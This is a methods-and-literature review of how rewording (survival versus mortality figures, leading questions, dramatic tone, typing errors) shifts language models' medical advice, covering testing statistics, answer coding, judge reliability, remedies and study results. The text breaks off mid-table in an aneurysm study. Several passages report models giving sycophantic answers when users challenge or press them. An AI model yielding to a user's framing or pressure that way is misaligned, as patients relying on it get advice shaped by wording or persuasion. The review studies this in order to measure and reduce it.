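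### Repeated runs and the arithmetic of noise

The tester should start a fresh conversation for every prompt and switch off any memory of the user. The Meta researchers found that earlier conversation containing personal details made models more likely to agree inappropriately, even when the details were someone else's. The tester should also run each prompt many times, because one answer can't show whether a model always recommends surgery or does so slightly more often than not.

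Suppose a model recommends surgery with probability $p$ under survival wording and $q$ under mortality wording, and otherwise recommends radiation. If the researcher takes one answer from each frame, the two disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

Some of that disagreement would occur without any change of wording. Two answers under survival wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two under mortality wording with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these is the same-frame disagreement,

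$$p(1-p) + q(1-q).$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $(p-q)^2$.

If the probability of recommending surgery is $p = 0.8$ under the original wording and $q = 0.5$ under the new one, answers from different frames disagree 50% of the time and answers from the same frame 41% of the time. The excess is 9 points, although recommendations for surgery have fallen by 30 points. A shift of 10 points would produce an excess of 1 point. Because a large change in the advice can produce a small excess, readers who see only the two disagreement rates may badly underestimate the change.

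The excess also doesn't show the direction of the shift, since $(p-q)^2$ is the same whichever frame favours surgery, so the results must include the signed shift, $p-q$, as well. The signed shift can't replace the excess, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If mortality wording lowers the rate of surgery recommendations by 30 points in half the cases and raises it by 30 in the other half, the average signed shift is zero, while the excess is still 9 points.

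The noise baseline has to be measured in both frames. Yun and colleagues measured it using only pairs of answers to the positive question. With the probabilities above, the survival frame alone would give a baseline of 32% and an excess of 18 points, while the mortality frame alone would give a baseline of 50% and an excess of zero.

A model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses its words. Setting it to zero can reduce the noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting. For a one-word answer, temperature zero in effect rounds each answer's probability to 0% or 100%. A model that recommends surgery 55% of the time in one frame and 45% in the other would appear to reverse its advice completely, while one that goes from 95% to 55% would appear not to change. Temperature zero also doesn't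 reliably remove the noise. Zhang and colleagues used it throughout and still got different answers to identical prompts.

Single cases need a lot of runs. With ten runs per version and the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the standard error of the estimated shift is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{10} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.20,$$

or 20 points. A true shift of 30 points could easily be missed. With 100 runs per version, the standard error falls to about 6 points.

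### Coding the answers

A researcher can ask the model to choose from a list or let it answer freely. Answers from a list are easy to count, but a list containing only "surgery" and "radiation" leaves no way to answer that the choice depends on what the patient wants. The format can also affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed models' measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. Users mostly get free text, so the main test should use it, perhaps with a smaller multiple-choice version for comparison.

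For each answer, the coder should record which treatment it recommends, whether it hedges, and whether it advises for or against the action the user asked about. It also helps to distinguish a conditional recommendation from an answer that only tells the patient to ask her doctor. Zhang and colleagues' "uncertain" category could include both, although a conditional recommendation is much more useful.

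The disagreement formula shows why these codes have to stay separate. With several categories, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities of category $k$ in the two frames, the excess becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Suppose a model's answers under survival wording are 70% surgery, 20% hedges and 10% radiation. Under mortality wording, surgery might fall to 40%, with the lost 30 points going either all to hedges or all to radiation. The excess is 9 points either way, but in the first case the model commits to a treatment less often, and in the second it recommends radiation four times as often.

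Automatic measures of text similarity can't replace this coding, because two long answers can share nearly all their words and still differ on whether to operate. Yun and colleagues found that pairs of answers to matched questions were about as similar overall as pairs of answers to the same question, even though the matched questions produced conflicting conclusions more often.

Coding thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) checked the judge they used in *Why LLMs Give In* against a researcher and a licensed physician on 480 answers. Cohen's kappa between the judge's labels and the two humans' reconciled labels was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, the judge was also one of the five models they tested, so it graded some of its own answers.

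Judges can be sensitive to wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning on ten questions. One judge preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions, and another on seven. In a framing test, the answers being judged also often repeat the user's "90 live" or "10 die". If this makes the judge rate one answer as more hesitant, it could create an apparent framing effect or hide a real one. The researcher can replace those phrases with a neutral marker before judging, and have clinicians code a sample of answers from each frame without knowing which frame each answer came from.

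### Whether the sensitivity comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor scoring has led researchers to exaggerate how much models depend on wording. Many tests look for an exact string of words, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options without checking what it would write. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong, so a new prompt that changes the form of the answer seems to change the model's accuracy.

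The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the instructions for each. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged whether the answers were correct in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The older scoring also did well where it was flexible enough. On mathematics problems, for example, software could recognise equivalent expressions.

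This is a good reason to distrust framing results that depend on rigid scoring, but it doesn't show that framing effects in medical advice are an artefact. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format, not whether a risk was described in terms of survival or death. They also used questions with known answers, so their judge could compare each response with the correct one. That isn't possible when surgery and radiation are both reasonable.

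A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. A model that recommends surgery for half of 100 patients under each of two wordings could have reversed its advice for every patient. *FramingQA* (2026), a test covering law, medicine and finance, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across framings. In Hua and colleagues' own human check, only 52% of a set of very hard science questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all twelve versions.

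*JudgeSense* (2026) argues that even if using a judge removes the apparent sensitivity, researchers still have to measure the judge's own sensitivity. A framing effect is more convincing if it remains when clinicians code the answers and when researchers change the judging prompt.

### Counting cases as well as answers

Ten cases with 100 runs each produce 1,000 answers, but they provide less information than 1,000 separate cases would. Answers about the same patient tend to resemble each other, because some decisions are much easier to change than others. Ping and colleagues found that the medical question mattered more than the model. When users challenged an earlier answer, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had about 16 times the average odds of a sycophantic response, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation above average.

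Treating every answer as independent makes the results look too precise. Miller gives the example of a reading test in which many questions share a passage, where the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Zhang and colleagues address this by resampling whole scenarios. They draw 240 scenarios at random from their set, allowing repeats, keep all of each scenario's answers, and recalculate the result. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how much the result depends on which scenarios happened to be in the test.

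More runs can't make up for too few cases. In one of Miller's worked examples, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Basu's pilot used only two cases, with one run for each combination of case, model and value statement, so it can demonstrate the method but can't show how models respond to patients' values in general.

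Before testing any frames, the researcher should also test the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which compare samples known to differ. For medical advice, the null test could compare two batches of answers to the survival version. A positive control could add a breathing test result that rules out surgery. If the procedure finds a framing effect in the null test or misses the effect of the breathing test result, the coding or statistics may be at fault, and the researcher should fix the problem before drawing conclusions about the model.

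## Model experiments with the same probabilities in different words

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for framing effects within months of its release. The model read about a medicine that 100 ill patients had taken. In one prompt, 70 of the patients improved, and in the other, 30 did not. The model then had to say how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine's efficacy from 1 to 7. In all 11 runs of each prompt, it answered 5 under the positive wording and 4 under the negative wording. People who read almost the same prompts gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.6.

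The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the drug rather than advise on taking it, because the model tended not to give definite answers about medical decisions. It answered in whole numbers, so a small difference near a rounding boundary could have produced the full one-point difference.

The result was still hard to explain by people's dislike of losses, the usual account of framing effects, because a language model has nothing to lose. Suri and colleagues suggest that people write differently about patients who improve and patients who don't, and that a model trained to predict text picks up the difference. They add that language might cause part of the effect in people too.

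Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4 for recommendations. In one case, it recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when given survival figures and 12% when given mortality figures. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the same case.

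GPT-4's gap of 63 points is nearly twice the 34-point gap among physicians in the 1982 experiment, but those physicians were imagining they were patients and choosing for themselves. In the survey that asked doctors to advise a woman on removing her healthy breast, the gap was 18 points.

### Role-play and a famous case

Wang and Redelmeier prompted the two models to answer as 500 different clinicians, each with a specialty, a length of experience, a gender and a place of practice. The models' answers may therefore reflect what a clinician would say rather than what they would otherwise recommend, and clinicians do respond to wording. But an accurate imitation of the 1982 physicians would have produced a gap of 34 points, so imitation doesn't explain the whole result.

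The clinicians' characteristics also made little difference to the size of the biases, so the 500 clinicians were in effect 500 runs of much the same prompt. These runs measure GPT-4's behaviour on one case very precisely but provide little evidence about its advice on other decisions.

That one case is also among the best known in the field. Suri and colleagues avoided classic problems because the training text probably contains many discussions of them, and because developers may correct a model's answers to them. They had seen ChatGPT repeatedly fail a famous probability puzzle, then answer it correctly the day after one of them described the failure in a widely read post.

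A later experiment shows that a model's success on a famous problem can be misleading. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. One task asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev got the well-known version right in all 500 runs and an adapted version wrong in all 500.

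On the classic version, Jev chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. Although its choices barely changed, loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an adapted scenario, loss wording lowered that probability by about 11 points. The shift in the direction seen in people appeared only in the classic version, which many textbooks describe.

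This makes it plausible that the fame of the lung cancer problem added to GPT-4's gap. But fame alone can't produce a gap, since Gemini 1.0 Pro's training data very probably included accounts of the 1982 experiment too. In a 2026 editorial, Rodman and Zwaan raised a broader objection to all such cases. As *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises it, a case written to trigger a bias shows that the bias can occur, but not how often it affects real care.

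### Seven models and 240 decisions

The test by Zhang and colleagues is much broader, and its scenarios aren't famous. Each of the 240 scenarios describes someone considering an action, such as starting a treatment, investing savings or signing a legal settlement. The chance of a good outcome is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The gain version of a prompt gives that chance, while the loss version gives the chance of not getting the good outcome. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action, and rated its risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

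The answer changed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete comparisons (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 comparisons (0.63%). The other 98.1% of the changes were to or from "uncertain".

| Answer under gain wording | Answer under loss wording | Comparisons | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| No, or uncertain | Uncertain, or yes | 129 | 6% |
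| Yes, or no | No, or yes | 42 | 2% |

The third row counts the changes involving "uncertain" in which loss wording made the advice more favourable to acting, either from "no" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "yes". These are rare, and the other 94% of changes involving "uncertain" moved the advice against the action. If the models had merely been inconsistent, changes in the two directions would have been about equally common.

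Every model showed the effect, though to different degrees.

| Model | Answer changed | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average, but the other six still average 27%. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table, and these results may not hold for them.

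Loss wording had a smaller effect when success was more likely. Averaged over all seven models, it raised the risk score by 0.54 points when the chance of a good outcome was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. One possible reason is that the loss version contains a large number when success is unlikely ("80% chance that it will not") and a small one when success is likely.

Loss wording also changed the models' confidence in their answers, raising it by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success and lowering it by 0.14 at 80%. The models may have moved from "uncertain" to a firm "no" when the odds were poor, and from "yes" to "uncertain" when they were good. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues report the changes in risk and confidence at each probability but not the changes in the recommendation.

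The paper doesn't report results for the 60 medical scenarios separately, even in its appendix. Its 32.4% rate is an average over health, money, careers and legal disputes, so the rate for medical advice alone could be higher or lower.

To measure ordinary inconsistency, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it was opposite. Allowing for noise, this 27-point difference is what would appear if about a quarter of the cases switched completely and the rest were unaffected by the wording. The original templates gave a similar rate of change, so their stiff phrasing doesn't explain the effect.

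The ranking of the models is less certain. In the conversational prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer 32.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.1%, the reverse of their order in the full test. Some of that difference may be chance, given that there were 32 scenarios, but the table's ranking still may not be a reliable guide for choosing an assistant.

### Whether "uncertain" is a harmless hedge

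Reversals were rare. The most common change, seen in about one comparison in five, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. In these cases the model became more definite, moving from leaving the decision open to advising against the action.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when three people with computer-science backgrounds rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters scored the answers to loss wording as more directive (3.55 against 3.23) and as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24). The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

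One of the medical prompts comes from a user with a chronic condition whose doctor has recommended a treatment. A model that moves from "uncertain" to "no" would tell her to reject her doctor's advice if she wrote "40% chance that it will not lead to a positive health outcome", but not if she wrote "60% chance that it will". In about one comparison in ten, the models moved from "yes" to "uncertain", a milder shift that might still lead a patient to put off a treatment she was about to start.

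With so few details in the prompt, a good adviser would probably say that it depends and explain on what. If "uncertain" is the closest available answer, loss wording made the advice worse in the comparisons that moved to "no" and better in those that moved from "yes". Both kinds of change count equally toward the 32.4% rate, so it measures inconsistency, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from bad advice.

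The models can be partly defended, because a user who writes about failure may be hinting at reluctance. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation may be justified when preferences are missing. This might excuse a model for gently asking about her doubts, but hardly for answering with a flat "no".

The defence doesn't cover the risk scores, because a patient's reluctance can change how much a risk matters to her but not how large it is. Loss wording raised the average risk score in all seven models, although the stated probabilities were the same. The scale's five points were not defined, so the scores might reflect a model's general attitude to the action instead of its estimate of the risk. If the scores do reflect how the models judged risk, they are clearer evidence of a fault than the changed recommendations are.

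The format may also exaggerate the changes. A user normally gets several paragraphs, where the only difference might be a slightly more negative tone. When a model has to pick one of three words, a slight difference either doesn't show or looks like a different recommendation. The models also ran at temperature zero, which makes this worse.

A test that allows only two answers forces an undecided model to pick one. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models the disease problem and three similar problems about money, equipment and land. Each model had to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and could not decline. All six chose the certain outcome less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. These gaps are much larger than the rate of reversals that Zhang and colleagues found, which may be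 because the models could not answer "uncertain". None of the problems involves advising a patient, and only the disease problem concerns health.

### What happens when the model can read more

Wording can have a larger effect when a prompt says almost nothing else about a treatment. Chandramouli and Gernand tested this by letting the models open "information cards" before choosing. Each problem had seven cards, covering matters such as cost, timing, side effects and the worst case. The table shows how far choices of the certain option fell under loss wording, in percentage points.

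| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

The gap between gain and loss wording shrank for most models when they had more information, but this may not mean they became less sensitive to wording, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. Without cards, the models already chose the certain option between 83% and 100% of the time under gain wording, so that figure had little room to rise, while the figure under loss wording had plenty. Any good reason to avoid the gamble would therefore shrink the gap, even if wording affected the models as much as before.

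The prompts with cards also had a different format from those without, which could explain part of the drop. Comparing two cards with four avoids that problem, but the results are mixed. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four, which is larger than its gap with no cards. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that very short prompts overstate the effect on medical advice, but no reason to expect that a long clinical history would remove it. A cleaner test would give the model a full history in which the extra facts favour neither treatment.

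### Reasoning models and money gambles

All six of those models answered directly. Many newer models, called "reasoning models", first work through a problem at length, and developers train them partly on mathematics. One might expect such a model to treat 60% success and 40% failure as equivalent.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) offers the strongest evidence for this view. The researchers gave 20 models and 360 people choices between money gambles, and the models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose in nearly the same way as someone who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 followed that pattern much less closely, and were more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. Comparisons between related open models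 pointed to training in mathematical reasoning as the main cause of the difference.

However, the gain and loss versions in this experiment describe different outcomes. In one pair, option A is an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and option B is $3,500 for certain. The loss version replaces winning with losing. On average, option A wins $4,000 in the first version, which is better than winning $3,500, and loses $4,000 in the second, which is worse than losing $3,500. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore switch from A to B.

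The scoring follows from this. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares of choices that go to option A in the two versions, the consistency score for a pair is

$$1 - \left| p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}}) \right|.$$

A model that always picks A in the gain version and B in the loss version scores 1. A person who takes the certain $3,500 and then gambles to avoid a certain loss also scores 1, and prospect theory predicts this pattern. Only someone who tends to pick the same option in both versions scores lower. This may be why people appeared less sensitive to framing than conversational models did, a result that Ge and colleagues found surprising.

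Their finding therefore doesn't establish that reasoning keeps medical advice from changing when the question is reworded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested in both experiments, was among the steady models on the money gambles but changed its answer in 32.6% of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-5, another reasoning model, changed its answer in 33.4%, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

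The most likely explanation is that arithmetic can settle a money gamble but can't settle whether to choose a treatment with a 60% chance of "a positive health outcome", because the prompt doesn't specify how good that outcome is or how bad the alternative would be. The model can easily convert 40% failure into 60% success, but it still has to judge whether 60% is good enough, and the wording can influence that judgment.

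Reasoning may also make a model consistent in an unhelpful way. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google with 2,507 physicians on ten medical scenarios. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but its recommendations hardly varied, and the models' answers differed significantly from the physicians' in every scenario. Such a model could pass a rewording test without taking the patient's values into account, like the imaginary model that always recommends surgery.

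### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" to their medical cases. The answers from OpenAI's model became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the ten biases disappeared. With a proportional reduction, GPT-4's gap on the lung cancer case would shrink from 63 points to about 59. The longer answers could also do harm, since a reader may put more trust in advice that discusses bias.

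That warning didn't name the bias or include instructions for countering it. Zhang and colleagues tried a more specific instruction on the same 32 scenarios and three models they had used to measure noise. They told the models to work out the chances of both success and failure, and to base their recommendations on those instead of on the positive or negative phrasing. The share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, so about two-thirds of the changes remained.

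Stating both probabilities in the prompt worked far better, with a rate of 6.7%. This method rewrites the user's sentence to give first the 60% chance of a positive outcome, then the 40% chance of none. The average difference in risk scores between the two wordings also disappeared.

The remedy turns the gain and loss versions into that same sentence before they reach the model, much as Tversky and Kahneman's decision maker converts every description to one standard form. The remaining 6.7% is about what one would expect from a model that answers the same prompt twice, and it is close to the 7.1% that Zhang and colleagues measured for repeated answers. The remedy doesn't make the model itself less sensitive to wording.

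It is still useful, because a developer can add such a step without retraining the model. In the 1985 cancer experiment, people who saw both figures answered much like those who saw only survival figures. A model shown both probabilities might likewise give the advice it would have given under gain wording, especially as the combined sentence puts success first. Zhang and colleagues report how often the paired answers differed, but not what the answers became, so their results don't show whether this happened. Reversing the order of the two probabilities would be an easy check.

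*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach and has the model do the rewording. The model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, drafts a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. The original prompts still differ, so any gain in consistency comes from these steps. On a test of social stereotypes, the method cut the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average across eight fairly small models.

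The stereotype test suits this method unusually well because a model can improve on it just by declining to choose more often. Its questions ask about two people from different groups without giving enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown". On a second test, with free-text answers, the gap between the wordings for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, narrowed only from 3.1 points to 1.7. Lim and colleagues didn't test medical advice, where an assistant that always declined to choose would be consistent but nearly useless.

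Both kinds of rewriting also need a figure that can be restated in the opposite frame. They can't help a user who writes only that a drug cuts her stroke risk by a fifth, because she hasn't given her baseline risk. The assistant has to ask her for it or estimate it from her age and health.

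## Model experiments with leading questions, first-person accounts and anxiety

A patient who asks "Is this drug dangerous?" may get an answer biased toward yes. Software can't correct for this by restating a probability in the opposite frame, because the question doesn't contain one. Yun and colleagues tested for this bias by supplying the same trial evidence with two opposite questions, so that both answers had to rest on the same trials.

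### Opposite questions about the same trials

The researchers took treatments and conditions from 368 Cochrane reviews, each of which gathers the clinical trials on a treatment, and inserted them into 16 pairs of templates, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Together with a smaller set in plain language, they had 6,614 pairs. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small medical models, answered each question in about 150 words, using the abstracts of the review's trials (about five on average).

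Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each answer by whether it implied that the main outcome with the treatment was higher, lower or the same relative to the comparison, or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they got the same label. To measure noise, the researchers also compared two answers to the same positive question.

| Questions | Agreement, same question twice | Agreement, opposite questions | Gap (points) |
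|---|---|---|---|
| All in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Four-message conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |

Random variation between answers caused much more disagreement than framing did. Models reached different conclusions in 23.8% of pairs when asked an identical question twice, and in 28.0% when asked opposite questions. If the wording completely switched the conclusion in some pairs and had no effect in the rest, it switched about one pair in 24. If it affected every pair equally, it moved about 20% of the answers from one conclusion to another, because the additional disagreement is the square of the shift. Both estimates assume that answers to negative questions vary no more at random than answers to positive ones.

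Some of the noise may come from the judge. It got 66.7% right on a harder test of reading trial evidence, and Yun and colleagues didn't systematically check its labels by hand. But agreement fell in all eight models, which would be unlikely if the wording had no effect.

The labels describe what the trials found, not what the patient should do. A shift in the model's answer is therefore harder to defend here than in a choice between surgery and radiation, because a patient's values don't affect whether a drug worked better than a placebo.

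In the four-message conversations, the user first asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was. She then mentioned a friend's good (or bad) experience and similar reviews online, asked the model to confirm that she should have (or avoid) the treatment, and finally thanked it and said she would follow its advice. The gap generally widened with each message, though not for GPT-5.1 or one of the medical models.

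Yun and colleagues suggest that repeated persuasion makes models more susceptible. But the later messages include a friend's experience, which provides weak evidence, and the final message attributes to the model advice it may never have given. The model's earlier answers also remain in its input, so a slight lean at the start may carry through the conversation. A conversation of the same length with neutral messages would help separate these causes.

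Yun and colleagues expected plain language to make the effect larger, since it might give a model less information. They rewrote the medical terms at about the level of an American ten-year-old, so that "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "womb cancer", and used the plain versions in two of the question types. Agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% in plain language and from 76.1% to 71.5% in technical language, and the difference between the two drops was well within chance. But the models had the same abstracts in both cases, whereas an assistant that searches for its own sources might find different ones for a patient who writes "womb cancer".

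### Whether the opposite questions are equivalent

Two questions can't be logically equivalent in the way that "90 live" and "10 die" are, because questions are neither true nor false. The closest test is whether a complete answer to one also answers the other. "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" pass this test, but several of the other pairs don't.

"Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" differ in more than the answer they lead toward, because a treatment can be neither entirely safe nor dangerous. A drug that often causes nausea but rarely anything worse might be one example. A model can therefore answer no to both questions without contradicting itself.

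The two questions about scientific evidence are further from equivalent. One is whether any studies show that X is "good for" Y, and the other is whether any show that it is "harmful for" Y. The right answer to both is yes if one trial found that a drug relieves pain and another found that it worsens it, and no if every trial was inconclusive.

"How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" are about the same quantity, but the second presupposes that the treatment works badly. This pair produced the largest framing effect. The pairs about relatives, friends and a doctor's opinion change the evidence as well as which way the question leans.

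Yun and colleagues' scoring partly corrects for this, because the judge looked for the same outcome in both answers. A model can correctly answer yes to both questions about studies and still describe the main result the same way. However, when asked about harm, a model may use most of its 150 words on side effects. If the judge then labels the main outcome "uncertain", the pair counts as a disagreement even though the model interpreted the trials the same way both times.

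The unequal pairs can't explain the whole effect, though. The comparison of plain and technical language used only the "how effective" and "does X work" questions, and its gaps of 3.6 and 4.6 points are about as large as the overall gap. A cautious reading is that leading questions modestly change how models summarise evidence, but the full set of templates doesn't isolate this effect.

### Tone, typing errors and style

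Patients also write in different styles. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered 61 questions about invented cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. A language model made some messages more dramatic, such as by adding "Oh god" to the start of one about a rash, and made others less certain. Simple software added typing errors or changed the punctuation, spacing or capitals.

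GPT-4 and three other models from 2023 and 2024 answered each version three times. A small language model then identified whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or similar. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the advice changed after an alteration than when the model answered the original again.

| Alteration | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
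|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Some of these changes could be dangerous. Dramatic language raised by 5.9 percentage points the rate at which models wrongly switched to telling patients to manage at home. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the increase.

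The smaller effects in the table are in some ways more convincing, because capital letters and extra spaces give no information about a rash, whereas a patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has reported it with less confidence. Llama-3-8B, a small model, rewrote the messages and extracted the advice, and was also one of the four models tested. Gourabathina and colleagues checked its work by hand but list this reliance on a model as a limitation.

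Later evidence on typing errors is mixed. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested three models on text damaged in three ways. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 conditions, and typing errors did less harm than missing words. But the models were classifying text or answering questions about a medical note, not giving advice.

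The same MIT group has twice compared models with people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students and four models judge original and altered cases. They concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured stability by mutual information, which is how much a rater's answer to the original case reveals about their answer to the altered one.

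This measure puts the models at a disadvantage. They recommended a test or referral for nearly every patient and managing at home for almost none, and mutual information is limited by how much the answers vary. A model that answers yes for 98% of patients can score at most 0.14 bits, even if it never changes an answer, while a student who answers yes for half of them can score up to 1 bit. The students' higher scores may partly reflect more varied advice. The students were less stable than the models in another comparison, where they read cases that a language model had rewritten as conversations or summaries.

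*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a newer comparison, is more persuasive because it uses ten qualified physicians and measures accuracy. When Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions, changes to tone and gender lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Because choosing cases this way makes the physicians look steadier, the models' losses are more informative than the comparison with physicians.

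In one of these cases, a cancer patient had "difficulty swallowing", which became "some difficulty swallowing" in the uncertain version. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit and a test, while the physicians still recommended both. "Some" makes the symptom sound milder, but trouble swallowing for a week still needs attention. In another case, uncertain language about stomach pain led all five models to add a test that the physicians thought unnecessary. So hesitant wording can lead models to recommend either less care or more.

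### Sixty-seven aneurysms

A patient's values usually matter little in deciding whether she needs to see a doctor, but they often matter more in deciding how to manage an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may burst. Doctors can monitor the aneurysm, fill it with coils through a tube threaded along the arteries (coiling), or open the skull and close it off with a clip (clipping). Either treatment can prevent a fatal bleed but can also cause serious harm.

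Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, used 67 real aneurysm cases from a hospital service in Melbourne, where a team of specialists had already decided what to do. They gave each case to Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in four versions. One was a clinician's third-person account, and another was the same account in the patient's voice. The other two added a closing statement to the patient's account, expressing anxiety about either having treatment or leaving the aneurysm untreated.

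Each model answered each version five times, making 4,020 runs, and the researchers took the most common answer.

| Adviser | Version | Don't treat | Coil | Clip | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Original case | 49 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude | Clinician's account | 44 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude | Patient, neutral | 39 | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude | Patient fears treatment | 39 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
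| Claude | Patient fears no treatment | 41 | 16 | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT | Clinician's account | 38 | 12 | 17 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | Patient, neutral | 38 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | Patient fears treatment | 37 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Patient fears no treatment | 35 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini | Clinician's account | 35 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
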